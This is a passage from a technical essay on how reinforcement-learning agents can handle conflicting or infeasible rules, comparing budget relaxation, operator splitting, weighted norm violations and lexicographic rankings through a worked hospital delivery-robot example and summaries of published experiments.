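$$10 - 60\xi_1 = 8 - 60\xi_2 = -60\xi_3, \qquad \xi_1 + \xi_2 + \xi_3 = 0.7.$$

The solution relaxes R1 by 0.3, R2 by 0.267 and R3 by 0.133. The robot takes route A on 40% of trips, takes route B on 36.7% and waits on 23.3%, and the multipliers settle at 18, 16 and 8. At this equilibrium, the hospital would gain nothing by relaxing R1 slightly more and R3 less by the same amount. The robot could replace some waiting with trips along route A, at a gain of 10 per trip, but the penalty for relaxing the limits would rise at a rate of 18 for R1 and fall at a rate of 8 for R3, a net increase of 10 that cancels the gain.

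The training algorithm hardly changes. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) works out that a quadratic price adds one term to the multiplier update, which pulls each multiplier down in proportion to its size. For the hospital, the update becomes

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(J_{C_i}(\pi) - d_i - \lambda_i/60)\big).$$

When R1's multiplier reaches 18, the new term is 0.3. This cancels R1's average overrun, and the multiplier stops rising.

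The price of 30 was arbitrary, however, and the robot's behaviour depends heavily on it.

| Price per squared unit of excess | Route A | Route B | Wait | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| 10 | 55% | 45% | 0% | 9.1 |
| 30 | 40% | 36.7% | 23.3% | 6.9 |
| 300 | 34% | 33.7% | 32.3% | 6.1 |

A penalty weight of 1 relaxes R1 so much that the rule has almost no effect. As the weight rises, the robot approaches an even split between the three choices, which is the smallest relaxation as measured by the sum of squares. Staff who could not decide how large the budgets should be must now choose a penalty weight, on a scale that depends on the rewards. A single weight for all the rules may still be easier to choose than three separate budgets.

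Ding and colleagues tested their method on three infeasible problems. The first was a randomly generated problem with 20 states and 5 actions, in which the rule required a benefit of 8 although no policy could achieve more than 5.56. Training relaxed the rule enough to make it feasible, and relaxed it less when relaxation was penalized more heavily. In the second, an agent had to spend as much time as possible at one location while collecting at least 7 units of reward at a second and 9 at a third. With a discount factor of 0.9, a whole run counts as only 10 steps, and meeting both minimums would take 14.5. Training relaxed both minimums, one more than the other. The third problem had the same minimums on a 10-by-10 grid. An algorithm without relaxation produced a policy that never monitored the main area, whereas the resilient policy divided its time between all three areas and earned more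 reward.

These problems are small, and the algorithms use exact values instead of estimates from experience. Falling slightly short of these rules also matters unusually little. A patrol that spends slightly too little time in an area has still done most of its job, but it is less clear that a robot has mostly obeyed R1 if it crosses the wet floor on 40% of trips.

The simpler of the paper's two algorithms also oscillated when the penalty for relaxing the limits was low, which its guarantee allows because it covers only averages over training. The other algorithm, which corrects each update using a prediction of the next one, converged to a stable policy. The hospital would need the second kind, because at multipliers of 18, 16 and 8 every choice is worth −8 after penalties, and a robot that simply takes the best option could keep switching between all three.

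A squared penalty on relaxation has a less obvious defect. Very small relaxations add almost no penalty, so training will loosen budgets that the robot could have met. With the feasible budgets of 0.4, a weight of 30 on the squared excesses makes the robot take route A on 51.7% of trips and route B on 48.3%, instead of 40% each, which exceeds both budgets. A relaxation penalty with a steep enough slope at zero avoids this, for the same reason that a large enough fixed penalty does.

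### The smallest shift from a diverging algorithm

Other methods relax the rules only if no policy can obey them. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) describes a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected rewards and costs are weighted sums of its entries. The set D contains every occupancy measure that some policy can produce in the environment, and the set C contains every one that satisfies the limits. The rules are infeasible if no occupancy measure is in both sets.

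The algorithm, Douglas–Rachford splitting, alternates between the two sets, updating a vector $w$ each round. It first finds a point $d$ in D that scores well on the objective and lies close to $w$. It then reflects $w$ through $d$, finds the point $z$ in C nearest to the reflection, and adds $z - d$ to $w$. If the sets overlap, the gap between $d$ and $z$ shrinks to zero and $w$ converges. If they do not, $z - d$ converges to the shortest gap between the sets, and $w$ keeps moving by that amount every round.

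So $w$ diverges at a steady rate, which gives the smallest shift of the limits that makes the rules feasible. The policy does not diverge. When the limits are budgets like the hospital's, $d$ converges to the best policy under the shifted limits. If the original rules are feasible, the shift is zero and the algorithm solves the original problem.

In the hospital example, the smallest shift that makes the rules compatible relaxes each limit by 0.233, and the robot then makes each choice a third of the time. With a step size of 1, the ordinary Lagrange multipliers also grow by an average of 0.233 per update, but the robot keeps switching between choices. Operator splitting instead converges to one stable, randomised policy.

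Grontas and colleagues warn that the drift can stall at a misleading value for several rounds, so a steady drift doesn't reliably show infeasibility. Their program instead reports infeasibility when the policy has almost stopped changing and still exceeds a limit, which is more informative than a rising multiplier.

The paper illustrates the method on a 25-by-25 grid with 45 obstacles. The agent travels from the top left corner to the bottom right, and on 5% of its moves it goes to a random neighbouring cell. One limit applies to a discounted measure of travel time, which equals 1 if the agent never arrives and 0.396 if it takes the quickest route, ignoring obstacles. The other applies to the discounted probability of a collision. With limits of 0.9 and 2×10⁻⁴, the agent can meet both by taking a longer route.

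No policy can meet both limits when they are set to 0.9 and 2×10⁻⁵. The agent mostly avoids obstacles, but heads for the destination if it happens to end up nearby. When Grontas and colleagues also tightened the limit on travel time to 0.6, the agent appeared to choose at random between two strategies, neither of which was a compromise in the ordinary sense. On some runs it took a route to the destination that was not safe enough, and on others it wandered in a safe part of the grid without arriving.

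The method requires a finite number of states and exact knowledge of how actions change them, which Grontas and colleagues call its main limitation. A robot that learns about the hospital by trial and error, with costs from a language model, does not meet these conditions. On random problems with 5,000 states and dense transitions, the method took about 11 seconds, compared with 757 seconds for a commercial solver that found slightly better policies.

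The earlier *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) needs less prior knowledge. It looks for a mixture of policies whose long-run measurements, such as costs, lie as close as possible to a target set. Each step is an ordinary reinforcement learning task with a suitable reward. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) first has the agent learn how the environment works, then deals with the limits.

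More recent theory suggests that ordinary training methods, with modest changes, could find a smallest relaxation. *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms* (Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor, 2025) proves that, on infeasible problems, an algorithm combining multipliers with a squared penalty on violations approaches a solution to the "closest feasible problem". Such a solution optimises the objective among those with the smallest sum of squared violations. The proof covers convex problems, so it does not apply to training a neural network.

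Problems near the border between feasible and infeasible are harder. *Best Approximation Optimal Control for Infeasible Double Integrator and Douglas--Rachford Algorithm* (2026) applies the same splitting algorithm to a standard control problem and recommends it for cases that are not too close to that border. Stradi and Marchesi (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, cover the border itself, where a policy can meet the limits but has no slack. When the constraints come from fixed distributions, the total violation over $T$ episodes grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, even if very cautious episodes cannot offset earlier violations. No such guarantee could extend to the hospital's rules, because if every policy overran by some fixed amount, the total would have to grow in proportion to $T$.

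### What counts as small

Suppose each trip carries medicine for five patients, and the engineer counts patients instead of trips. Each wait now counts as 5 under R3, and the budget becomes 0.5. The rule has not changed, but the same amount of waiting over the budget now gives an excess five times as large, and a squared excess 25 times as large. With the penalty weight still at 30, the robot waits on 10.8% of trips instead of 23.3%, and crosses the wet floor on 46.3% instead of 40%.

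Engineers rescale the costs to address this problem, but no scale is neutral. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) measures relaxation in units of the uncertainty in its safety estimates, which it derives from disagreement between several networks. This makes penalties comparable across states. It also permits larger violations where the estimates are less certain, though many safety engineers would want smaller ones there.

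The operator-splitting method avoids the problem of cost units because it measures distances between occupancy measures. Multiplying a cost and its budget by five leaves the set C unchanged. However, the answer depends on how the engineer lists the actions. Suppose the robot can wait in either of two parking bays, and both count as a breach of R3. Splitting an excess of waiting evenly between these two entries in the list halves its sum of squares. The smallest shift then has the robot waiting on 45% of trips and taking each route on 27.5%, so adding the second bay reduces the share of medicine that arrives from 67% to 55%.

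The answer also depends on how the excesses are combined. With a plain sum instead of a sum of squares, every policy that uses up all three budgets ties at a total excess of 0.7. If the reward breaks the tie, the robot crosses the wet floor on 80% of trips and makes each of the other choices on 10%. These percentages match those of the robot whose multipliers were capped at 100, because, as *Everywhere Learning* (2026) proves, capping the multipliers amounts to a sparse relaxation, one that changes the limits only where necessary. The engineer who capped the multipliers for stability had therefore also relaxed R1 and left the other two rules unchanged.

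### Breaches that cannot be partial

Although the relaxation is only 0.3, the robot breaks one rule completely on every trip and obeys the other two. Nobody can predict whether it will come through the quiet ward tonight or whether a patient's medicine will arrive.

Squaring the excesses favours this kind of mixture because it penalises concentrated breaches more heavily than spread-out ones. That is reasonable if each repeated breach does more harm than the last. For example, patients may sleep through one visit from the robot but not through five. It makes less sense for a wet floor, where each crossing carries about the same risk of a slip regardless of how many came before.

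For some prohibitions, even a rare breach is unacceptable. If the hospital had a rule against giving a patient someone else's medicine, even raising its budget from 0 to 0.1 would permit the mistake on one delivery in ten. Budgets on expected cost can allow rare breaches, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes them as soft constraints. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a limit on each action that depends on how much of the budget is left.

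Relaxation can also hide the conflict from the people who wrote the rules. Once training has raised the budgets, the robot meets all of them, so a compliance report will show no violations. The hospital would need to see the original budgets beside the new ones to notice the conflict.

### Unequal prices and hard limits

Defenders of relaxation can reply that the penalties need not be equal. If the hospital considers slips more serious than noise or delay, it can raise the penalty for R1 to 300 and leave the others at 30. The robot then crosses the wet floor on 14.3% of trips, enters the ward on 49.5% and waits on 36.2%. This also answers part of the objection about units. Counting five patients instead of one trip had the same effect as multiplying R3's penalty by 25, so the choice of units does no harm if someone then sets the penalties with those units in mind. But the staff must then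 decide how many disturbed nights are as bad as one fall, and they cannot derive that judgement from any definition of "smallest".

*Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) lets a humanoid robot relax its safety limits, but not its control limits, when it cannot meet all the safety limits at once. The paper warns that with badly tuned weights, the robot may commit large safety violations in order to follow its intended movement closely.

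With a squared penalty on relaxing R1, the robot exceeds the budget for wet floors by at least a little, however high the penalty, so a rule that must hold needs a hard limit. If the hospital gives R1 a budget of zero and forbids any relaxation of it, only the other two rules can be relaxed to resolve the conflict. With a penalty weight of 30 on each of them, the robot takes route B on 56.7% of trips and waits on 43.3%.

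*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) tests this kind of arrangement on a simulated car that learns from 1,000 recorded drives. One rule limits the car's total acceleration, which includes braking. The other requires it to brake hard enough to stop before a pedestrian. If a pedestrian steps out at short range, the car may be unable to obey both. The training algorithm puts a squared penalty on violations of each rule. It holds the penalty for the pedestrian rule constant and steadily lowers the penalty for the acceleration rule, until the car breaks the acceleration rule wherever the two conflict.

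| Training method | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Expert driver in the recordings | 18% |
| Acceleration rule only | 31% |
| Both rules with equal penalties | 14% |
| Pedestrian rule hard, acceleration rule relaxed | 0% |

With equal penalties, the car violated both rules less than the expert did but still hit pedestrians in 14% of runs. The toy car is a favourable case because few people would hesitate over which of its two rules to relax. The convergence proof assumes convexity, which the car's neural network does not satisfy, and it assumes that some policy can obey the hard rule. If a hospital made R1, R2 and R3 all hard, the method could not relax any of them.

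## Weighing one broken rule against another

With relaxed budgets, the hospital robot breaks different rules on different trips. A human porter would more likely decide that a missed delivery is worse than a wet-floor crossing, cross the floor, and obey R1 again on the far side. People with clashing duties often suspend the least important one, and only for as long as they have to. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, give the example of a driver who leaves the lane to get round a parked car. The driver still accepts the lane rule and follows it again a few seconds later.

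A program can imitate the porter if each rule has a weight, a number for how bad it is to break that rule. Suppose the hospital gives R1 a weight of 1, R2 a weight of 5 and R3 a weight of 50. The penalty is then 1 for route A, 5 for route B and 50 for waiting, so the staff can predict that the robot will take route A on every trip.

Any weights that made R1 the lightest would lead to the same choice. The exact numbers matter once the robot is uncertain. Suppose R2 applies only during rest hours, and there is a one-in-ten chance that they have begun. Route B then has an expected penalty of 0.5, less than the certain penalty of 1 for the wet floor, so the robot should go through the ward. This choice depends on how much more R2 matters than R1, not just on which matters more, and that is the best argument for using numbers.

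The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes attempts to make automated cars choose the lesser violation when no lawful action exists, such as swerving into the wrong lane to reduce the harm of a crash. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) attaches penalties to traffic rules so that an agent can break some of them when the stakes are high. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) presents a detailed method for weighing rule violations when the outcomes of a robot's actions are uncertain.

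### Why the chance of full obedience is no guide

Kasenberg and Scheutz call their rules norms, the usual term in logic-based work for rules that forbid, require or permit something. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, handles conflicts between norms badly. If an agent ought to do two incompatible things, the logic implies that it ought to do something impossible. Because anything follows from an impossibility, a hospital robot using this logic could then conclude that any action is obligatory, including pouring the medicine away.

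Another approach is to choose the policy with the highest probability of obeying every norm. Under the hospital's three rules, that probability is zero whether the robot takes route A, takes route B or waits, so this approach cannot rank the policies.

Rare conflicts cause the same problem, because a rule that must always hold fails at the first breach. If the floor is wet on 1% of trips, the robot has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 trips without a conflict, and that chance approaches zero as the number of trips grows without limit.

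### Keep or suspend

Kasenberg and Scheutz write each norm in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to true-or-false statements. "Always" means that a statement holds now and at every later step, so R1 becomes "always, the robot is not on a wet floor". "Until" means that one statement holds until another becomes true, so a norm against interrupting people can require that the robot does not talk until the person has stopped talking.

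Software turns each norm into an automaton, a machine that reads which statements are true at each step and moves between a fixed set of states. The automaton for "always undamaged" needs only two states. It starts in the first and moves permanently to the second if any damage occurs. The planner combines the robot's physical situation with the current states of all the automata, so the robot's choices can depend on what has already happened.

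At every step, the robot also chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps a norm, the automaton moves as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state, as if that step had not happened, and the robot incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight. A driver who suspends the lane rule for four steps therefore incurs its weight four times, then continues as if the rule had never been broken. The total violation cost is

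$$\mathrm{Viol} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\, u_{i,t},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of norm $i$, and $u_{i,t}$ is 1 if the robot suspends that norm at step $t$ and 0 if it keeps it. The discount factor γ keeps the total finite even if the robot has to suspend a norm for ever.

The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total. If $V(x)$ is the lowest expected cost from a combined situation $x$, whose physical part is $s$, then

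$$V(x) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, \min_u \Big[\sum_i w_i u_i + \gamma V(x')\Big].$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of each next physical state $s'$, and $x'$ is the combined situation that results from $s'$ and the choices $u$. The robot must pick its action $a$ before it knows the outcome, but it decides which norms to suspend afterwards. The planner applies this equation repeatedly until the values converge. It also steers the robot away from situations in which it could never satisfy the norms again, whichever ones it suspended.

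Rewards affect only the choice among actions that minimize the violation cost. Raising route A's reward from 10 to 1,000 would therefore not change the weighted choice, whereas a fixed Lagrange multiplier would have to be set higher as the reward grew to have the same effect.

The idea builds on minimum-violation planning. Tůmová and colleagues give the robot a reward for each requirement it satisfies and look for the path with the highest total. Their algorithm needs one search, while a brute-force method might have to try every subset of the requirements. They assume that the outcome of every move is certain, so their method cannot weigh a breach that might or might not happen. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a survey, treats the least-penalty version as a standard problem called minimum-violation synthesis.

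### The vacuum-cleaning robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested their planner on a simulated robot that cleans two rooms while a human wanders between them. They used a discount factor of 0.99 and gave keeping the rooms clean a weight of 1, not interrupting a human who is speaking 5, avoiding damage to the robot 200, and preventing injury to humans 40,000. A one-in-200 chance of injury to the human therefore counts as much as certain damage to the robot.

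In the simplest scenario, cleaning is the only norm, and the robot cannot always obey it because the human keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot occasionally suspends the norm to recharge, because with a flat battery it could never clean again. The other scenarios involve conflicts between norms.

| Situation | Robot's choice | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot | Wait for it to evaporate | 2.97 | Vacuum it | 200 |
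| Broken glass, with no way to warn the human | Vacuum it | 200 | Leave it for one step | At least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, with the human on the phone | Interrupt the call and leave the glass | 103.96 | Vacuum it | 200 |

The puddle takes three steps to evaporate, and the discounted costs of a dirty floor are 1, 0.99 and 0.98. In the second case, the human has a 12.5% chance of walking into the room at each step, so the expected cost of injury is 5,000 and the dirty floor adds 1. In the third, the robot needs one step to reach the human, who has an 80% chance of still being on the phone, so the expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The other 100 is the discounted cost of leaving the glass on the floor forever.

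These choices are sensible, but the first two comparisons are so lopsided that many other weights would have given the same result. The third is closer and depends on the discount factor. If it were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 200, and the total would be 203.98. The robot would then vacuum the glass and damage itself, even though the importance assigned to clean floors had not changed.

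Explicit norms also let a robot report which ones it broke and why. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, built a simulated shopping robot that answers "why" questions. It finds the best plan that would have done what the user asks about, then compares the norms that plan violates with those its own plan violates. When asked why it did not leave with everything, it replies that this would have broken more important rules. But the explanations require actions with deterministic outcomes, so they do not cover the risks that made numerical weights attractive.

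### Where the weights come from

Kasenberg and Scheutz chose their weights by hand. This can work well if the designer knows everything an agent could gain by breaking a rule. In *NormGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents have to follow a hidden norm, an agent earns 10 points for each of two goals and loses 20 for each violation and 0.1 for each step. An episode has at most 100 steps, so a shortcut can save no more than 10 points. An agent that breaks the norm therefore always scores lower than one that reaches the same goals without breaking it. The hospital, however, has no list of everything its robot could gain by breaking a rule.

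Asking the staff for numbers may not help much. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that end users find such weights hard to interpret, and recommends inferring them from users' choices. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, learn weights from comparisons, rankings or demonstrations while preserving safety guarantees. They tested the method on robot navigation and Formula 1 data. Weights can also come from text, as in *ROMAN* (2026), where a language model scores the severity of traffic violations and experts review the results.

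In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), Kasenberg and Scheutz tried to infer the weights an agent gives its norms by watching how it behaves. The agent moves around a 3-by-3 grid and tries to spend its time in a good cell, but a bad cell lies on the direct route. It takes that route if the weight on avoiding the bad cell is less than about 1.8 times the weight on being in the good one. As the ratio rises, it takes a short detour, then a longer one. Above a ratio of 14, it gives up on the good cell.

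The algorithm learned weights from ten short episodes of each of these four patterns. The weights reproduced the agent's policy exactly for three patterns, but for the pattern in which the agent gave up on the good cell, the learned policy was wrong in some states.

Even in the successful cases, the learned weights could be far from the true values. When the true weights were equal, the algorithm gave the good cell about twice the weight of the bad one. The error made no difference in that grid, where both ratios lead to the direct route, but it could matter in a building with a different layout. Similarly, a hundred trips on which porters cross a wet floor instead of entering the ward would suggest that R1 weighs less than R2, but not whether R2 weighs 5 or 50 times as much.

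### Many small breaches against a grave one

Suppose a robot must make 60 separate wet-floor crossings to deliver medicine to another part of the hospital, and there is no way through the quiet ward. Ignoring discounting, the total penalty is 60 for the crossings and 50 for a missed delivery, so the robot leaves the medicine undelivered.

This may be reasonable, since each crossing could cause a fall. But a manager who chose 50 to mean "much more important" may never have considered how many crossings a delivery is worth. With a weight of 1,000, the robot would still give up at just over 1,000 crossings.

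Tůmová and colleagues observe that powers of two can reproduce a strict ranking. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, each requirement outweighs all the lesser ones together. This works because each requirement counts only once, as either satisfied or not. If the hospital used the same weights but penalized each crossing, five crossings would outweigh a missed delivery. The penalty in *NormGym* has a similar limit. A violation loses 20 points, and in episodes of more than 200 steps a long enough shortcut could save more than that.

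Kasenberg and colleagues made two changes that address this problem. They gave each norm a priority as well as a weight, so that no number of lower-priority breaches can outweigh a higher-priority one, and weights settle conflicts only between norms of equal priority. They also penalized each broken norm once, however long the breach lasts. With this second change alone, the 60 crossings would incur a total penalty of 1, and the robot would deliver the medicine.

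However, crossings after the first would then carry no penalty, so the robot would have no reason to avoid other wet floors on the same trip. The designers can restore the incentive by writing a separate norm for each object, as they did to penalize the shopping robot for every item it stole. With a separate norm for each wet patch, crossing 60 patches would again bring a penalty of 60. The hospital therefore has to decide what counts as one breach, because the sentence "do not cross wet floors" doesn't specify it.

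Counting steps is also a crude measure of how serious a breach is. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that their measure depends mainly on how long a violation lasts, and that this is probably wrong for real moral norms. For example, an injury can take only a moment. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines a violation's spatial extent with its duration, which could distinguish a car slightly over a lane boundary from one entirely in the wrong lane.

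### Discounting future wrongs

With a discount factor of 0.99, a breach 100 steps in the future counts for only 37% as much as one now. For the vacuum-cleaning robot, an injury to the human 528 steps from now would count for less than damage to the robot today. Few people would accept that as a moral principle, and Kasenberg and Scheutz call discounting debatable. Of the two alternatives they consider, planning for a fixed number of steps is similarly short-sighted, while minimising the long-run average weight of violations per step ignores temporary violations, such as a single injury in an infinite future.

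Discounting can also hide an accumulation of small breaches. If the hospital robot makes its 60 crossings on consecutive steps and γ is 0.99, their total cost is about 45 instead of 60. That is less than 50, the cost of abandoning the medicine at the start, so the robot now makes the delivery. With γ at 0.98, even an endless series of crossings would never cost more than 50. The planner needs γ to keep its sums finite, but the choice of γ also affects how the robot weighs a patient's need for medicine against the risk of falls.

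Kasenberg and colleagues drop the discount and focus on runs that end, such as a shopping trip. They also exclude norms that require something to happen infinitely often. Their approach therefore suits a robot making a single delivery better than one that has to keep a building clean indefinitely.

### More rules and less knowledge

Each extra norm doubles the number of keep-or-suspend combinations, so four norms have 16 and 25 have more than 33 million. The planner must also track the joint state of all the automata. Kasenberg and Scheutz conclude that this exponential growth makes their method impractical for real systems. The 2020 version drops the keep-or-suspend choices, but its running time still grows exponentially with the number of norms.

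Some later systems handle more rules by using simpler ones. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) evaluates a real-time driving planner against 25 rules at different priority levels. The planner checks each rule at a single moment, for example whether the car is too close to a pedestrian or cyclist. These checks use no automaton to remember earlier events, so they do not suit rules that depend on history, such as "no lava after water".

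The original planner also needs the exact probability of every outcome, which a robot in a new building would not have. *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. In one test, a simulated robot had to keep visiting several bases and a supply station, but obstacles might surround one of the bases. The robot learned to visit that base when the risk was low and to skip it when the risk was high.

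Their violation cost counts how many basic statements, such as "the robot is at the supply station", would have to change for a step to comply. The method uses one number to weigh all violations against completing the task, so it does not distinguish minor rules from serious ones. The researchers suggest a separate automaton with no relaxation for requirements that must always hold.

Cai, Mann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the approach to a simulated car and a quadrotor whose dynamics are unknown. A path planner finds a route that violates the task as little as possible, and the vehicle learns to follow it in short stages through deep reinforcement learning. The vehicle no longer needs a model of its own motion, but the planner still needs a map of the goals and obstacles.

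A hospital robot could learn in this way how its wheels behave on a wet floor, but it would still have to recognise that the floor is wet. The Q-learning method assumes that the agent can always observe which labels apply to its current location. However, the vision-language models that Tabbara and colleagues tested missed many violations. Even a weight of 40,000 has no effect on a robot's behaviour if the robot does not notice the breach.

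## Ranking the rules in a strict order

However large a rule's weight is, breaking the rule can still be traded off against other things, so enough wet-floor crossings can outweigh a missed delivery. Many people think some rules should never be traded off. If a hospital forbids its robot to give a patient someone else's medicine, no amount of time saved should count in favour of breaking that rule.

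A lexicographic order works like a dictionary, which sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. No gain on a lower rule can make up for any loss on a higher one, so the staff never have to say how many times worse one breach is than another. They don't have to guess a budget either. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer may want the safest possible policy without knowing how much safety the environment allows.

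A ranking also always selects some action, even when every action breaks a rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes ranked rules for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. The paper uses no concept of infeasibility, because a car must choose the least catastrophic option even when all its options are catastrophic.

### Filtering the actions

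The basic algorithm takes the rules in order of rank and discards actions as it goes. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the agent's estimate of how well it will do on rule $i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. For a prohibition, this is minus the expected number of violations from then on. The algorithm starts with the set $K_0$ of all available actions and computes

$$K_i = \big\{a \in K_{i-1} : Q_i(s,a) = \max_{a' \in K_{i-1}} Q_i(s,a')\big\}.$$

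The agent keeps the best actions for the first rule, then the best of those for the second, and so on. The reward comes last, as if it were the lowest-ranked rule. Each step leaves at least one action, since one of the remaining actions must be the best.

Suppose the hospital ranks R3 above R2 above R1. R3 rules out waiting and R2 rules out route B, so the robot takes route A on every trip. Weights of 1, 5 and 50 gave the same result for a single crossing, but under the ranking the robot would make the delivery whether it took 60 crossings or 6 million.

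That last figure also counts against the ranking. Each crossing could cause a fall, and with R3 at the top, no number of prevented falls could justify one undelivered dose. The argument for a strict order is much stronger for a ban on giving out the wrong medicine than for R3, because most staff would break R3 to prevent a serious accident.

### Allowing near-ties

In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) uses an example with three actions to show how severe a strict ranking can be.

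| Action | Value under the rules | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Strict ranking picks action a, giving up 5 units of reward to avoid an expected 0.2 violations, which could mean a one-in-five chance of a single violation. Alcaraz's alternative keeps every action whose value is within a tolerance δ of the best. With δ = 0.3, the cut-off is −0.3, so a and c both remain, and c is chosen because it has the higher reward.

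Alcaraz compared the two versions on a simulated taxi, using a separate argument-based program to judge which acts were violations. On the Taxi-D map, a useful shortcut crosses a small patch of pavement, where one rule forbids driving. The agent with a tolerance of 1, enough for one violation, took the shortcut and earned more reward than the strict agent, which avoided it. The tolerance worked as intended, but the experiment cannot show whether the shortcut was acceptable, since on a real street that would depend on who was standing on the pavement.

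The tolerance also applies again at every decision. Once the taxi is back on the road, it could again avoid any further violations, but a tolerance of 1 permits another one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the accumulated loss for each of the two highest-ranked objectives in their own algorithm is at most δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the tolerance. With γ at 0.99, as in Alcaraz's experiments, a tolerance of 1 gives a limit of 100 violations, with later ones counting for less.

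Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints*, use the same relation in reverse. They multiply the allowed total loss by 1 − γ and use the result as the tolerance at each step. If the allowed total is one violation, the tolerance is 0.01. But driving onto the pavement adds a whole violation in a single step, so this tolerance would forbid the shortcut altogether. A fixed tolerance per step therefore can't express "one violation per trip", because the agent would have to keep count of its violations.

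Alcaraz also suggests setting the tolerance at a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions. At 10%, the cut-off in the example is −0.1, and the agent picks a. However, adding a terrible action could make the agent less careful. If it could also take an action with a value of −5, the cut-off would fall to −0.5 and it would pick c.

### What training can guarantee

The filter needs accurate values, which an agent has to learn. Skalse and colleagues prove that their value-based algorithm converges to a policy that is optimal under the ranking. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The tolerance must also be greater than zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. Presumably this means the smallest nonzero difference, since an exact tie, such as the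 one between routes A and B under R3, would otherwise make the condition impossible to meet. The researchers acknowledge that this difference generally can't be known in advance.

Their other family of algorithms uses Lagrange multipliers but avoids the divergence that the hospital's budgets caused. The agent first learns to do as well as it can on the top rule. It then improves on the second rule, subject to a limit that keeps its performance on the first close to the level it reached. Since the agent has already reached that level, some policy must meet the limit, and a small tolerance provides the slack that Slater's condition requires. In practice, the agent learns all the objectives at once, but learns the lower-ranked ones more slowly.

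Skalse and colleagues compared these algorithms with three constrained methods, including the one by Tessler and colleagues, running each ten times in three environments.

- In a pole-balancing task with a safe region for the cart, the ranking algorithms and two of the constrained methods all learned fairly safe behaviour. The value-based ranking algorithm earned the most reward of these.
- In a grid with unsafe squares, where 10% of moves went in a random direction, the value-based algorithm was the safest of all but earned no reward. The two multiplier-based ranking algorithms were about as safe as the best constrained methods and earned more than any of them.
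- At a busy road junction, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 for each collision, every method crashed about as often as an agent acting at random. Their rewards still rose during training.

At the junction, the car crashes as often as a random driver but reaches its destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because an agent that can't improve on its first objective still improves on the second. However, the result is not reassuring for a ranking that puts safety first. The grid result shows the familiar problem of inaction.

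These algorithms handle long lists of objectives well, unlike Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner. On randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states and four actions, learning time grew more slowly than the number of reward signals.

### Ranking with thresholds

A designer can also decide in advance what level of compliance is good enough. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) distinguish a tolerance, such as a traveller wanting to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time, from a threshold, such as wanting to arrive within 30 minutes. Once an objective reaches its threshold, further improvement no longer counts, and the agent turns to the next objective.

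Suppose the hospital uses its budgets of 0.1 as thresholds. The robot then satisfies R3 if it waits on at most 10% of trips, and R2 if it takes route B on at most 10%. No policy that does both can also satisfy R1, so the robot gets as close as it can by using both other budgets in full. It takes route A on 80% of trips, takes route B on 10% and waits on 10%.

Capping all the multipliers at 100 produced the same percentages, but only because route A had the highest reward. If route B had had a higher reward than route A, the capped robot would have gone through the ward on 80% of trips, whereas the ranked robot would still cross the wet floor.

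Still, staff who rank R3 first may not expect the robot to leave medicine behind on one trip in ten to satisfy their lowest-ranked rule. Under the budget, this many missed deliveries do not count against the robot.

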